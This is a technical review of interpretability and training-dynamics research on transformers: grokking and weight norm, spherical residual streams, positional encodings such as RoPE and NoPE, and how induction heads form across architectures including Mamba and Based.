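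In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) at which a network normally generalizes, then held other networks at fixed multiples of it. An MLP held 15% below that norm generalized after a median of 1,492 steps, and one held 30% above it took 27,925. Over most of this range, the delay grew exponentially with the norm. *Omnigrok* (2022) places memorizing solutions above a critical weight norm. Truong and colleagues' networks could also generalize above it, but took much longer.

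The effect was larger in a one-layer attention model without normalization, where going from 15% below to 15% above raised the median from 718 to 73,966 steps. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights above its usual size delayed generalization by at most about a factor of two. Normalization undoes most changes in the scale of whatever comes before it, so the size of those weights matters much less.

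### Putting the residual stream on a sphere

When only the MLP's input is normalized, the residual stream keeps its length, which still reaches the logits. Yildirim removed length from the whole path by dividing the stream by its own length after every addition:

$$h \leftarrow \frac{h+F(h)}{\lVert h+F(h)\rVert}$$

All the stream's vectors then lie on a sphere of radius 1. Each logit is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the final vector and the vector for that answer, so it always stays between -10 and 10.

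Yildirim trained ten seeds of each design on 30% of the pairs. On addition modulo 113, at a learning rate of 0.0001, networks with layer normalization took an average of 54,160 epochs to generalize, while networks on the sphere, trained without weight decay, took 2,480. The sphere networks' training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate memorization phase, and all ten seeds reached 100%. On multiplication modulo 113, the sphere networks took an average of 2,200 epochs to reach 95% test accuracy, compared with 28,220 for networks with layer normalization. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the sphere networks' logits preserved more than 99% accuracy, which shows that they still had a Fourier-type solution.

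This design changes several things at once. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) separated their effects in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* by training ten seeds with every combination of four changes: the sphere, fixed-length output weights, logits multiplied by 10, and weight decay. The table gives the number of runs that exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs and the average epoch at which they did so.

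| Weight decay | Output weights | Logit scale | Without sphere | With sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | free | 1 | 2 of 10 (44,100) | 10 of 10 (4,500) |
| yes | free | 10 | 10 of 10 (21,900) | 10 of 10 (2,760) |
| yes | fixed length | 1 | 10 of 10 (24,680) | 10 of 10 (660) |
| yes | fixed length | 10 | 10 of 10 (9,420) | 10 of 10 (820) |
| no | free | 1 or 10 | none | none |
| no | fixed length | 1 | none | 9 of 10 (911) |
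| no | fixed length | 10 | none | 10 of 10 (1,240) |

With weight decay, the sphere made generalization 8 to 37 times faster. But with free output weights and no weight decay, all the runs on the sphere failed, probably because growing output weights can raise the logits just as longer vectors would. Networks without the sphere often still generalized, but more slowly. Hampton and colleagues also point out that the sphere changes the size of the vector that produces the logits, so these runs can't separate the effect of the geometry from that of the size.

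Networks that generalized sooner did not always continue to generalize. In a separate comparison of two-layer networks, the full spherical design passed 95% after an average of 1,608 epochs, compared with 18,368 for the ordinary network. At epoch 50,000, however, 20 of the 25 spherical networks were above 95%, compared with 23 of the 25 ordinary ones.

### Uniform attention

Yildirim's other intervention replaced learned attention with uniform attention. A network can do modular addition using only the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, and Yildirim suspected that learned attention gives it additional ways to memorize particular pairs. With uniform attention and layer normalization, all ten seeds reached 100% test accuracy, again without a separate memorization phase.

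Yildirim's runs with uniform attention also used a different optimizer setting, which might have contributed. Hampton and colleagues' experiments on networks without normalization provide a check. Only two of ten runs generalized with learned attention, after 44,100 epochs on average, while all ten generalized with uniform attention, after an average of 4,880. This fits the entropy account, because uniform attention has the highest possible entropy. The Pizza algorithm is also unlikely to cause the delay, since uniform attention favours that algorithm.

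### Permutations and the limits of the symmetry explanation

If the sphere helped only by making training more stable, it should help on other tasks too. Yildirim tested this on permutations of five elements. The network has to work out which of the 120 permutations results from applying two in succession, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Training used 30% of the 14,400 pairs and ran for up to 100,000 epochs. With layer normalization, eight of ten seeds generalized, after 39,900 epochs on average. Networks on the sphere learned the training pairs perfectly, but none of the ten seeds generalized, with or without weight decay.

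Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task. Modular addition has a solution made of circles, where all the information is in the direction. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition, and the known solutions for permutations use more complicated structures.

Networks with uniform attention and layer normalization still generalized on permutations, averaging a peak test accuracy of 99% over five seeds, though no faster than with learned attention. This is surprising, because Yildirim describes uniform attention as making the network insensitive to order, and only 840 of the 14,400 pairs give the same result in either order. The normalization probably lets the network distinguish order. If the network normalizes each token's vector together with its position vector before averaging, the same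 permutation contributes differently in first and second place.

Hampton and colleagues found failures that the symmetry explanation, though plausible, doesn't readily account for. Subtraction has the same circular structure as addition, with the second angle reversed. Yet the full spherical design, whose embeddings start with some circular structure, succeeded at subtraction on only one of ten seeds. It also failed on all ten seeds for addition modulo 59, but succeeded on all ten modulo 97. With 10 or more layers, it failed even on addition modulo 113, while at least nine of ten ordinary networks succeeded at each depth tested.

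Hampton and colleagues did not train ordinary networks on subtraction or modulo 59, so they can't rule out that those tasks just need more data. Power and colleagues found that operations in which order matters tend to need more data, and 30% of the pairs modulo 59 is only 1,044 examples. The permutation experiment did include ordinary networks, but it covers only one task.

A looser version of the constraint can work on language. nGPT, a transformer that also keeps its vectors on a sphere, trained 4 to 20 times faster on text, but Yildirim notes that its learned scaling factors partly relax the constraint.

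### Learning rate and weight decay

The optimizer's settings can change the timing of generalization about as much as the architecture does. When Yildirim raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the average time to generalize for networks with layer normalization fell from 54,160 epochs to 7,800. The average for sphere networks without weight decay fell from 2,480 to 820, so their advantage shrank from about 22-fold to less than tenfold.

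Part of the reason is that AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, scales weight decay by the learning rate. Besides following the gradient, each update multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. A learning rate six times higher therefore also shrinks the weights about six times as fast. When Truong and colleagues removed this effect by holding the weight norm fixed, raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

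*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* finds that weight decay has the most influence on when a network generalizes. On addition modulo 97, its transformer never generalized within 400,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.01. The average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at 0.1 to about 24,000 at 5, although the trend in between was uneven and each value had only three seeds. With weight decay tuned separately for each design, the transformer's delay was 1.9 times the MLP's.

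The effect of weight decay is less clear on the sphere. At the higher learning rate, adding it delayed generalization from 820 to 1,560 epochs in Yildirim's networks, but sped it up from 1,240 to 820 epochs in Hampton and colleagues' corresponding networks.

The choice of learning rate can reverse a result. Singh and colleagues multiplied a network's output by a constant $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ delayed generalization when they also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, as earlier work had done, but made it happen sooner when they kept the learning rate fixed. They compared the normalization placements at one learning rate and one weight decay, so tuning each variant separately could change the ordering they found.

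## Positional encodings and which attention heads track position

Modular addition gives the same answer in either order, so most of the networks discussed so far hardly needed information about token position. Language models do need it, and designers can supply it in several ways. The choice affects which attention heads track position and how easily those heads form during training.

### How position enters the attention score

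Before scaling and the softmax, the match score between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ is $q_t \cdot k_s$. A NoPE model doesn't adjust this score for position, so in the first layer, two copies of a word get the same score from a given query wherever they appear.

A model with absolute positions has a vector $p_t$ for each position, either learned or fixed in advance, and adds it to the token's embedding $e_t$. The query and key matrices act on the sum, so each query and key has a content part ($c$) and a position part ($p$), and the score has four terms:

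$$q_t \cdot k_s = q^c_t \cdot k^c_s + q^c_t \cdot k^p_s + q^p_t \cdot k^c_s + q^p_t \cdot k^p_s$$

ALiBi and T5, a language model from Google, leave the embeddings alone and add a number that depends on distance:

$$q_t \cdot k_s + b_{t-s}$$

T5 learns these numbers during training. ALiBi fixes them at $-m(t-s)$, with a slope $m$ for each head.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates pair $i$ by an angle $\theta_i$ for every step along the text. The score then becomes

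$$\sum_i \lVert q^{(i)}_t\rVert\,\lVert k^{(i)}_s\rVert \cos\big(\theta_i (t-s)+\varphi_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d_{\text{head}}}$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle from key to query before rotation. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

In T5 and ALiBi, moving a key from two tokens back to seven changes the attention score by the same amount whatever the words are. A head can give higher scores to certain words and to certain distances, but it can't favor a different distance for each word. Under RoPE, the effect of distance depends on the lengths and angles of the query and key vectors, so one head can attend two tokens back for one word and seven back for another. Absolute positions fall in between, because two terms in their score let a word interact with a position, but that position is a place in the text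 rather than a distance.

### One head for distance

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference affects the learned mechanism. They trained six-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer on random sequences, using five seeds per encoding. In the distance task, each sequence contains two trigger words, and the model must predict which range the distance between them falls into. In the counting task, the model must count how often any of 20 trigger words occurs, so position is irrelevant.

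RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached 92.6% accuracy on test data. Absolute positions came second and ALiBi did poorly, while T5's biases and NoPE failed, with NoPE at 3.5%. On the counting task, ALiBi did worst, and RoPE reached 69.4% compared with 77.7% for NoPE. Gu and colleagues call RoPE's counting result weak in one place and strong in another, but "strong" is hard to justify when RoPE trailed NoPE by about eight points.

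They then zeroed the output of each head in turn. In the RoPE model trained on distances, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made almost no difference. A model with eight layers behaved the same way. Gu and colleagues call this the single-head deposit pattern. It did not appear in the RoPE model trained on counting, or with any other encoding on the distance task. With absolute positions, several early-layer heads mattered to differing degrees, and with NoPE, T5's biases and ALiBi, no head stood out.

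Low accuracy weakens some of these comparisons. Ablating a head can barely reduce the accuracy of a model that starts at 3.5%, so a flat ablation profile doesn't show that NoPE spreads position tracking across its heads. The model may not track position at all. The same problem applies to the model with T5's biases, which also failed at the task. The model with absolute positions offers the best comparison because it had learned much of the task.

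### Adding, restricting and splitting RoPE

When Gu and colleagues added absolute position vectors to the RoPE model's embeddings, the first layer's heads shared position tracking more evenly, but a dominant head appeared in a deeper layer. They also applied RoPE to only some heads and left the rest as NoPE. Accuracy on distances stayed close to its best with just one or two RoPE heads. In these partial models, the dominant head was sometimes in the second or third layer.

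The second result suggests that the pattern arises because one head is enough for this task, and once that head works, the others have little left to learn. This explanation depends on the task as much as on RoPE, and it doesn't explain why absolute positions gave a more even spread.

Another test used multi-head latent attention, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compresses keys and values to save memory. Each head has a content part without rotation and a separate part with RoPE, and adds their scores:

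$$q^{\text{content}}_t \cdot k^{\text{content}}_s + (R_t\,q^{\text{rot}}_t)\cdot(R_s\,k^{\text{rot}}_s)$$

Here $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$. A head can therefore match content without any effect from distance. In this model no single head was indispensable, and accuracy was high on both tasks:

| Attention | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| NoPE | 3.51% | 77.69% |
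| Multi-head latent attention | 88.34% | 97.41% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement in counting to mixing the two kinds of score. That can't be the whole explanation, since NoPE scored 20 points lower even though it has no positional signal to interfere. Multi-head latent attention also changes the number of heads and compresses their inputs, and either change could contribute.

The last test examined where a model keeps its positional information. In the model with absolute positions, subtracting the position vectors from the activations did more damage at every layer than subtracting random vectors of the same length. The model therefore keeps using the position vectors in the residual stream, where they can also help mark the first token as an attention sink. In the model with both RoPE and absolute positions, the difference disappeared after the second layer. Looking for position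 in the activations of a RoPE model may therefore reveal little, even though the model uses position whenever it computes attention.

### The gradient argument

Gu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Training adjusts a score $S_{ts}$ according to its gradient, which for softmax attention is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S_{ts}} = a_{ts}\Big(\Lambda_{ts}-\sum_{r\le t} a_{tr}\Lambda_{tr}\Big)$$

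where $\ell$ is the loss, $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $\Lambda_{ts}$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the value at $s$. Now add up these gradients over all $N_d$ examples in which the trigger words are $d$ tokens apart. For RoPE, Gu and colleagues derive a total of at least

$$N_d\,(a_*\,\eta - C\chi)$$

Here $a_*$ is the smallest attention weight on the relevant token, $\eta$ is the weakest learning signal from that token, and $C\chi$ bounds the interference from other tokens. If the signal outweighs the interference, the examples reinforce one another. For ALiBi, the paper constructs a batch of examples whose gradients cancel exactly.

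The second half of the argument is about depth. Suppose one head in the last layer receives a slightly stronger gradient than the others. If each layer multiplies this advantage by a factor above 1 as the gradient travels backwards, the advantage is largest in the first layer. A factor of 1.2, for example, would increase it about 2.5-fold over the five steps from layer 6 to layer 1.

The argument assumes that each layer changes the size of gradients only within fixed limits, that every example supplies a learning signal of the same sign at the relevant token, and, for ALiBi, that the value matrix responds to some direction that the query and key matrices do not.

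These assumptions don't establish a difference between RoPE and ALiBi. The derivation of the lower bound never uses the rotation, so it would apply to any softmax head that meets the second assumption. The cancelling batch for ALiBi violates that assumption because it pairs examples with opposite signals, and nothing shows that such batches are typical in training. The ablations are better evidence that the encoding matters.

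Gu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a training bias rather than clean modularity. This reading is sensible because the dominant head appears only on the task that needs distances and moves to another layer when the design changes. They suspect it also explains why RoPE models struggle with texts longer than those in training, but they have not tested this.

### Fast and slow rotations in language models

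In models trained on real text, many heads track position, and RoPE's frequencies help distinguish them from heads that match content. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, 2024) examined Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They measured the length of each rotating pair in the queries and keys, which limits how much the pair can contribute to the attention score. Most of the length was in the slowly rotating pairs. Two heads in the first layer stood out because they used the fastest pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token, regardless of what the words were.

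In the RoPE formula, each pair contributes most when $\theta_i(t-s)+\varphi_i=0$, so a previous-token head can work by having $\varphi_i=-\theta_i$, which puts the peak one token back. One pair isn't enough to pick out that token. At one radian per token, the cosine is 1 for the previous token but also 0.96 for the token seven places back, because the pair has rotated almost a full turn between them. A second pair at half the speed contributes 1 and -0.99 at these two distances, so the totals are 2 and -0.03.

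A slow pair is nearly useless for this purpose but well suited to matching content. At a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, a perfect match 1,000 tokens away still has a cosine of 0.995. Over long enough texts, even this slow rotation adds up and weakens the match. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with only one rotating pair can't reliably attend to a chosen word at every distance. They also proved that a NoPE head can't single out the current or previous token by its score, because all copies of a repeated word have identical keys and so receive equal weight.

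They therefore tried removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs. In 2-billion-parameter models, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and by a negligible amount, from 6.4429 to 6.4422, on a set of instructions. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459 and 6.468. These results suggest that models can do without the slowest rotations, but only weakly support the view that slow pairs carry content and fast pairs carry position.

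Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) defined the two kinds of head more exactly in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head is positional if its scores stay in place when other tokens swap places, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. They proved that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly. They then gave language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, swapped entries, and measured how each head's attention changed. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally.

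The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which indicates even attention. This seems to conflict with the findings on Gemma 7B, where the positional heads relied on the fastest pairs. The method may explain the discrepancy, because it averages attention over blocks of text. A pair that turns by one radian per token completes a circle in about six tokens, so averaging would remove much of its pattern.

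These measurements on language models are correlational. For a causal test, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and a single rotation frequency that they chose. The positional task was to return the symbol at a given position, and the symbolic task was to return the number attached to a given symbol. The models learned the positional task only at relatively high frequencies and the symbolic task only at low ones. When the frequency was too low for the positional task, accuracy suffered most in the middle of the sequence. A third task, finding the latest occurrence of a repeated symbol, required both abilities. Models with one frequency failed at it, while models with one non-rotating pair and one suitable rotating pair succeeded. The available frequencies therefore determine what such a small head can learn, though every head in a large model has many frequencies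 and can use whichever suit the task.

### Diagonal attention patterns

If a head always attends a fixed number of tokens back, its attention weights form a diagonal line in a plot of queries against keys. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such lines in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head if, averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, it gave at least 10% of its attention to tokens at one distance. All three models had such heads for distances under five tokens. When the prompts were random tokens, most of these heads still gave the line more than half as much attention as usual, so the pattern does not depend on meaningful text.

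This is because these heads largely ignore content. Before rotation, their queries or keys point in almost the same direction for every token, even though the residual streams vary a great deal. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, this happens because all token embeddings share a common component, which the query and key matrices pick out. The lengths and the angles $\varphi_i$ in the RoPE formula are then nearly constant, so the score depends almost entirely on distance, and the line appears at distances where the sum of the cosines peaks.

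Cheng and colleagues tested the role of the frequencies by removing the rotation from six of the 64 pairs at a time. The line weakened most when they did this to fast pairs, less for medium-speed pairs and least for slow ones. Because they intervened on full-sized language models, this result is stronger evidence for the role of fast pairs than the length of those pairs alone. They also proved that gradient descent produces such a head in a simplified two-layer transformer, given a shared component in the embeddings and suitable frequencies.

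Cheng and colleagues call the pattern intrinsic to the architecture. The random prompts show that it is a stable property of the trained models, but all three models use RoPE and have learned weights. Attributing the pattern to the architecture would require comparing them with models trained with other encodings.

### What happens when a model learns its frequencies

RoPE's frequencies are normally fixed before training. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) let training adjust them, with one extra parameter for each of the 32 pairs, shared across all heads and layers. They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Fast pairs kept roughly their original speeds, while the slowest nearly stopped rotating, much as Barbero and colleagues had proposed.

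One pair also came to dominate the positional part of the score. It completes a circle in about 2.2 times the training length, or roughly 4,500 tokens for models trained on 2,048. Within the training length it therefore turns less than half a circle, and its contribution falls steadily with distance, like an ALiBi bias. This complicates the division between fast positional pairs, which can pick out an exact neighbour, and slow content pairs, because a slow pair can also supply a general preference for nearby text.

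Models with fixed frequencies had no such dominant pair, and training instead spread the positional signal over several weaker pairs. These models could have represented nearly the same distance penalty, because standard RoPE with heads of this size includes a pair that completes a circle in about 4,700 tokens.

The practical gain was small but consistent. At the largest size, standard RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to reach the same loss. When Karypis and colleagues took the learned frequencies from one 217-million-parameter model and fixed them from the start in another, the new model gained 64% of the improvement. The rest seems to depend on learning the frequencies and the other weights together.

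### How soon positional heads form

A NoPE model can in principle work out positions from the causal mask, because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, investigated why such models still learn more slowly. At the start of training, they measured gradients showing how strongly a small change in the weights would push each head towards attending to the current or previous token. These gradients were smaller under NoPE than under RoPE in every layer, with a wider gap in deeper layers.

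If every token in a text is the same word, all the keys in a NoPE head are identical, so the head spreads its attention evenly. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, and the MLP treats each position alike, so the next layer also receives identical inputs. The gradients for queries and keys are therefore zero, and no head can learn to attend more to one position than another. Real texts contain different words, but at the start of training their embeddings are small random vectors that lie close together. Gelberg and colleagues proved that this near-uniformity persists through every layer and keeps the positional gradients small. RoPE avoids the problem because it rotates each key according to its position, which makes even identical keys differ.

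Gelberg and colleagues conclude that attention heads for the current and previous token form more slowly under NoPE. They infer this from gradients at the start of training and did not follow the heads as they formed. The loss curves are consistent with this conclusion, as half-billion-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens had a higher loss throughout training with NoPE.

They then trained a model with RoPE for 14 billion tokens, removed it from every layer, and trained for the last 2 billion without any positional encoding. The resulting model, called DroPE, matched the loss of the model that had used RoPE throughout and beat the one that had never used it. A NoPE architecture can therefore represent a solution as good as the RoPE one, but training without RoPE from the start doesn't reach it within the same budget. The loss is not enough to tell whether the same heads still track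 position after the removal or other heads now do.

The method also works on models that have already been trained, with up to 7 billion parameters. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM recovered over 95% of its performance after training on fewer than 5 billion more tokens, under 1% of its original training. Removing the encoding also helped it with longer texts. It averaged 30.5 across four long-text tasks and a search for one fact hidden in a long text, compared with 19.9 for the best method that kept RoPE and rescaled its frequencies.

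### The same circuit under RoPE and NoPE

Models with different positional encodings can learn the same circuit. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small models on 512-symbol sequences of 0s, 1s and square brackets. The brackets mark off four regions, and the model must count the 1s in each. Each model has one attention head in an encoder, which reads the sequence, and one in a decoder, which gives the count for each region.

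In the best NoPE model, each 1 in the encoder attends only to the brackets before it, and the mixture of opening and closing brackets indicates which region it is in. The decoder's head then attends to the 1s in the requested region and to a marker at the start of the sequence. The marker is essential because attention weights sum to one. If the head attended only to 1s, its output would be the same for five of them as for twenty. If the marker receives as much weight as ten 1s, for example, five 1s get a third of the attention and twenty get two thirds, and the model can determine the count from this share.

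The best RoPE models used the same circuit as successful NoPE models. They kept the relevant information in slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, where the rotation hardly matters. But RoPE models were much more likely to find a good solution, while NoPE models often failed. An encoding can therefore change the chance that training finds a circuit without changing the circuit itself. Golkar and colleagues trained only three seeds of each design, so the exact odds are uncertain.

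Models with learned absolute positions did considerably worse than the best NoPE models. They could have matched the NoPE models by setting all their position vectors to zero, but they instead learned rough estimates of the count that varied with position. Other models had good accuracy but used methods that did not generalize. Some used closing brackets in place of the start marker and failed when Golkar and colleagues reduced the number of regions to three. Others used the zeros in the input and failed on shorter sequences.

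### Absolute and relative positions in previous-token heads

The previous-token head, which supplies the input to an induction head, can also work with either absolute or relative positions. With absolute positions, the head must learn a separate association for every pair of neighbouring positions (2 with 1, 3 with 2, and so on), whereas with relative positions it needs only one, for "one token back".

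Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compared how strongly training forms these associations in a two-layer transformer. The training sequences contain trigger words, each always followed by the same word. For absolute positions they draw on an earlier theorem by Alberto Bietti and colleagues. After one training step on each of the relevant matrices, the association between positions $t$ and $t-1$ has a strength roughly proportional to

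$$\frac{P(t-1)}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)$$

where $P(t-1)$ is the probability that a trigger first appears at position $t-1$. If this probability is the same everywhere, the association is about nine times weaker at position 100 than at position 10. The model therefore tends to miss patterns late in the text. For relative positions, Wang and Sato proved that the strength is the same at every position, because examples from the whole sequence train one shared association.

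With relative positions, the head in this model learns to link "one token back" with the words it saw in training, so it fails on words it has never seen. The absolute version still works on those words because it links positions to positions. The relative encoding here adds a distance-specific vector to each key, so neither result carries over directly to RoPE.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned positions need more layers to reassemble split words because they must first compute distances. But a single first-layer head can attend to the previous token using absolute positions, so the architecture doesn't require an extra step. If learned positions do delay reassembly, the more likely reason is that training has to form many associations instead of one.

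Wang and Sato show that three layers are enough to build an induction head in a model with no positional encoding (NoPE), compared with two in a model with positional encoding. This is compatible with the proof that a NoPE head can't pick out the previous token by itself, since an earlier layer can use the causal mask to supply the missing information. Canon layers, a form of short convolution, can substitute for much of the positional encoding by giving each token direct access to the tokens just before it.

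## Direct access to the previous token and the formation of induction heads

An ordinary transformer uses an attention head in one layer to copy each token's identity to the next position, and an induction head in a later layer to search for that copy. Several newer designs instead do the copying with a simple mix of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can compare these designs with ordinary transformers to test how much of the induction circuit's usual form comes from the architecture.

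### Smeared keys

A one-layer attention-only transformer can't form this circuit because it has no earlier layer to do the copying. Allen-Zhu (2025) points out in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that adding an MLP makes induction possible in principle, since attention can gather most of the text into one position and the MLP can then compute the answer. But this takes a lot of width. A one-layer model with RoPE needed vectors with at least 128 entries to copy 500 tokens, while 16 entries were enough for a two-layer model.

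Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle by blending each key with the one before it, which they call smearing:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The values stay unchanged.

The table below shows what the last B in the sequence A B C A B attends to when B's query scores 10 against B's ordinary key and 0 against the others, and $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$.

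| | A | B | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with ordinary keys | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Smeared key | 0.1 A | 0.1 B + 0.9 A | 0.1 C + 0.9 B | 0.1 A + 0.9 C | 0.1 B + 0.9 A |
| Score with smeared keys | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention with smeared keys | 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With ordinary keys, the head splits its attention between the two Bs, whose values contain no information about C. Smearing the keys shifts almost all the attention to C, and the head raises C's logit. The blend has to favour the previous key, because C and both Bs would get the same score at $\sigma(\alpha)=0.5$.

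Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary transformers with two or more layers, this difference jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models never show this jump. With smeared keys, one-layer models did show it, and deeper models showed it earlier.

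This intervention is better evidence than the shared timing because it addresses a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues had considered, in which models learn to combine layers in general during this window and gain many abilities at once, including induction. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so its improvement must have another cause. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for large models as weak, because deeper networks may also use more complicated mechanisms.

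### Shifting keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, blended the values as well as the keys:

$$\hat k_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat v_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each set of keys and values has its own four weights, which can become negative during training. A smeared key is the special case in which $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are positive and sum to one, $\beta_1 = 1$, and $\beta_2 = 0$.

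Direct access to the previous token can save width as well as a layer. In the two-layer circuit, the residual stream at C has to hold both "C" and "preceded by B". A known construction therefore uses vectors twice as long as the token embeddings, and still only approximates an ideal induction head. Xu and colleagues proved that a single layer with shifted keys and values can implement the ideal head exactly, without the extra width. They acknowledge that this comparison of two constructions doesn't prove that every two-layer solution needs the extra width.

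Their experiments used random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. With vectors of 1,024 entries, a standard one-layer transformer struggled. A standard two-layer transformer and a one-layer transformer with shifting both learned the task perfectly, but the one with shifting learned much faster and had half the parameters. Giving the standard model four layers didn't make it learn faster. With vectors of eight entries, the standard two-layer model learned very poorly.

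The benefit was specific to induction. Shifting neither helped nor hurt on a task that required memorizing which token follows a given pair, as expected if it makes the induction circuit easier to form but doesn't affect memorization.

Shifting also improved language models. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the average over eight benchmarks was 38.6 with shifting and 36.5 without. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8 and 38.1. Xu and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, on private data, though a 1.5-billion-parameter model with shifting had a lower training loss on all five seeds they tried.

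Some of the gain may come from more stable training rather than better induction. At a learning rate of 0.01, the standard 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to train with any of the five seeds, while the model with shifting converged every time. If blending neighbouring keys and values does stabilise training, it would help at the high learning rate used for the 2.9-billion-parameter models.

### Where the model stores an association

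A model can also succeed at recall by a different mechanism, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the mechanisms that seven architectures use for associative recall. In this task, the model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. (Here "key" and "value" are tokens in the text, not the vectors inside an attention head.) After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. The main experiment used 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture.

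Three of the architectures matter most here:

- **Attention** is an ordinary transformer.
- **Mamba** is a state space model, a recurrent design that reads the text once and keeps a running state of fixed size. Before each recurrent update, a short convolution mixes every token with the three before it.
- **Based** alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, a form of attention without the usual softmax that can also work from a fixed-size state.

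Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where each model links C with 3. They replaced the first C with another token, which removes the information needed to answer. Then they ran the corrupted sequence again and restored the vector from the intact run at one position in the input to the second layer.

If restoring the vector at the 3 recovers the correct answer, the first layer must already have copied C's identity to that position, as in a standard induction circuit. If restoring the vector at the first C recovers it, the first layer has not yet linked C to the 3, and the second layer makes that link. If restoring the vector at the final C is enough, the first layer has already retrieved what the model needs.

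The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with vectors of 256 entries.

| | Intact | Corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

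The transformer and Based store the association at the value token. Mamba and DeltaNet, another recurrent design, finish the retrieval within the first layer. Based is the most informative case because it has the same two-stage mechanism as the transformer but uses a convolution instead of a previous-token head.

Two models with the same design can also differ. A smaller Mamba, with vectors of 32 entries, scored 74.4% when intact. Restoring the key position brought the score back to 70.9%, so this model did this computation in its second layer.

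### The convolution inside Mamba

The measurements between layers don't show how Mamba forms the association in a single layer. Arora and colleagues therefore varied the width of its convolution. Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution or with a width of 1, which gives access only to the current token. It succeeded once the width reached 2.

They then repeated the restoration test on the convolution's output. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity to the next key. In "C 3 F 9", it brings C and 3 together at F. The recurrent part then only has to keep the pair and retrieve it later. (A width of 2 can't reach from C to F, so models with that setting must form the link elsewhere, most likely at the 3.)

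Arora and colleagues count this as induction because Mamba first links a key with its value and then retrieves the value. Their definition is reasonable for comparing what architectures compute, but it covers more than the standard circuit, in which the association is stored at the value token. A test designed to detect that circuit would miss nine of these ten models.

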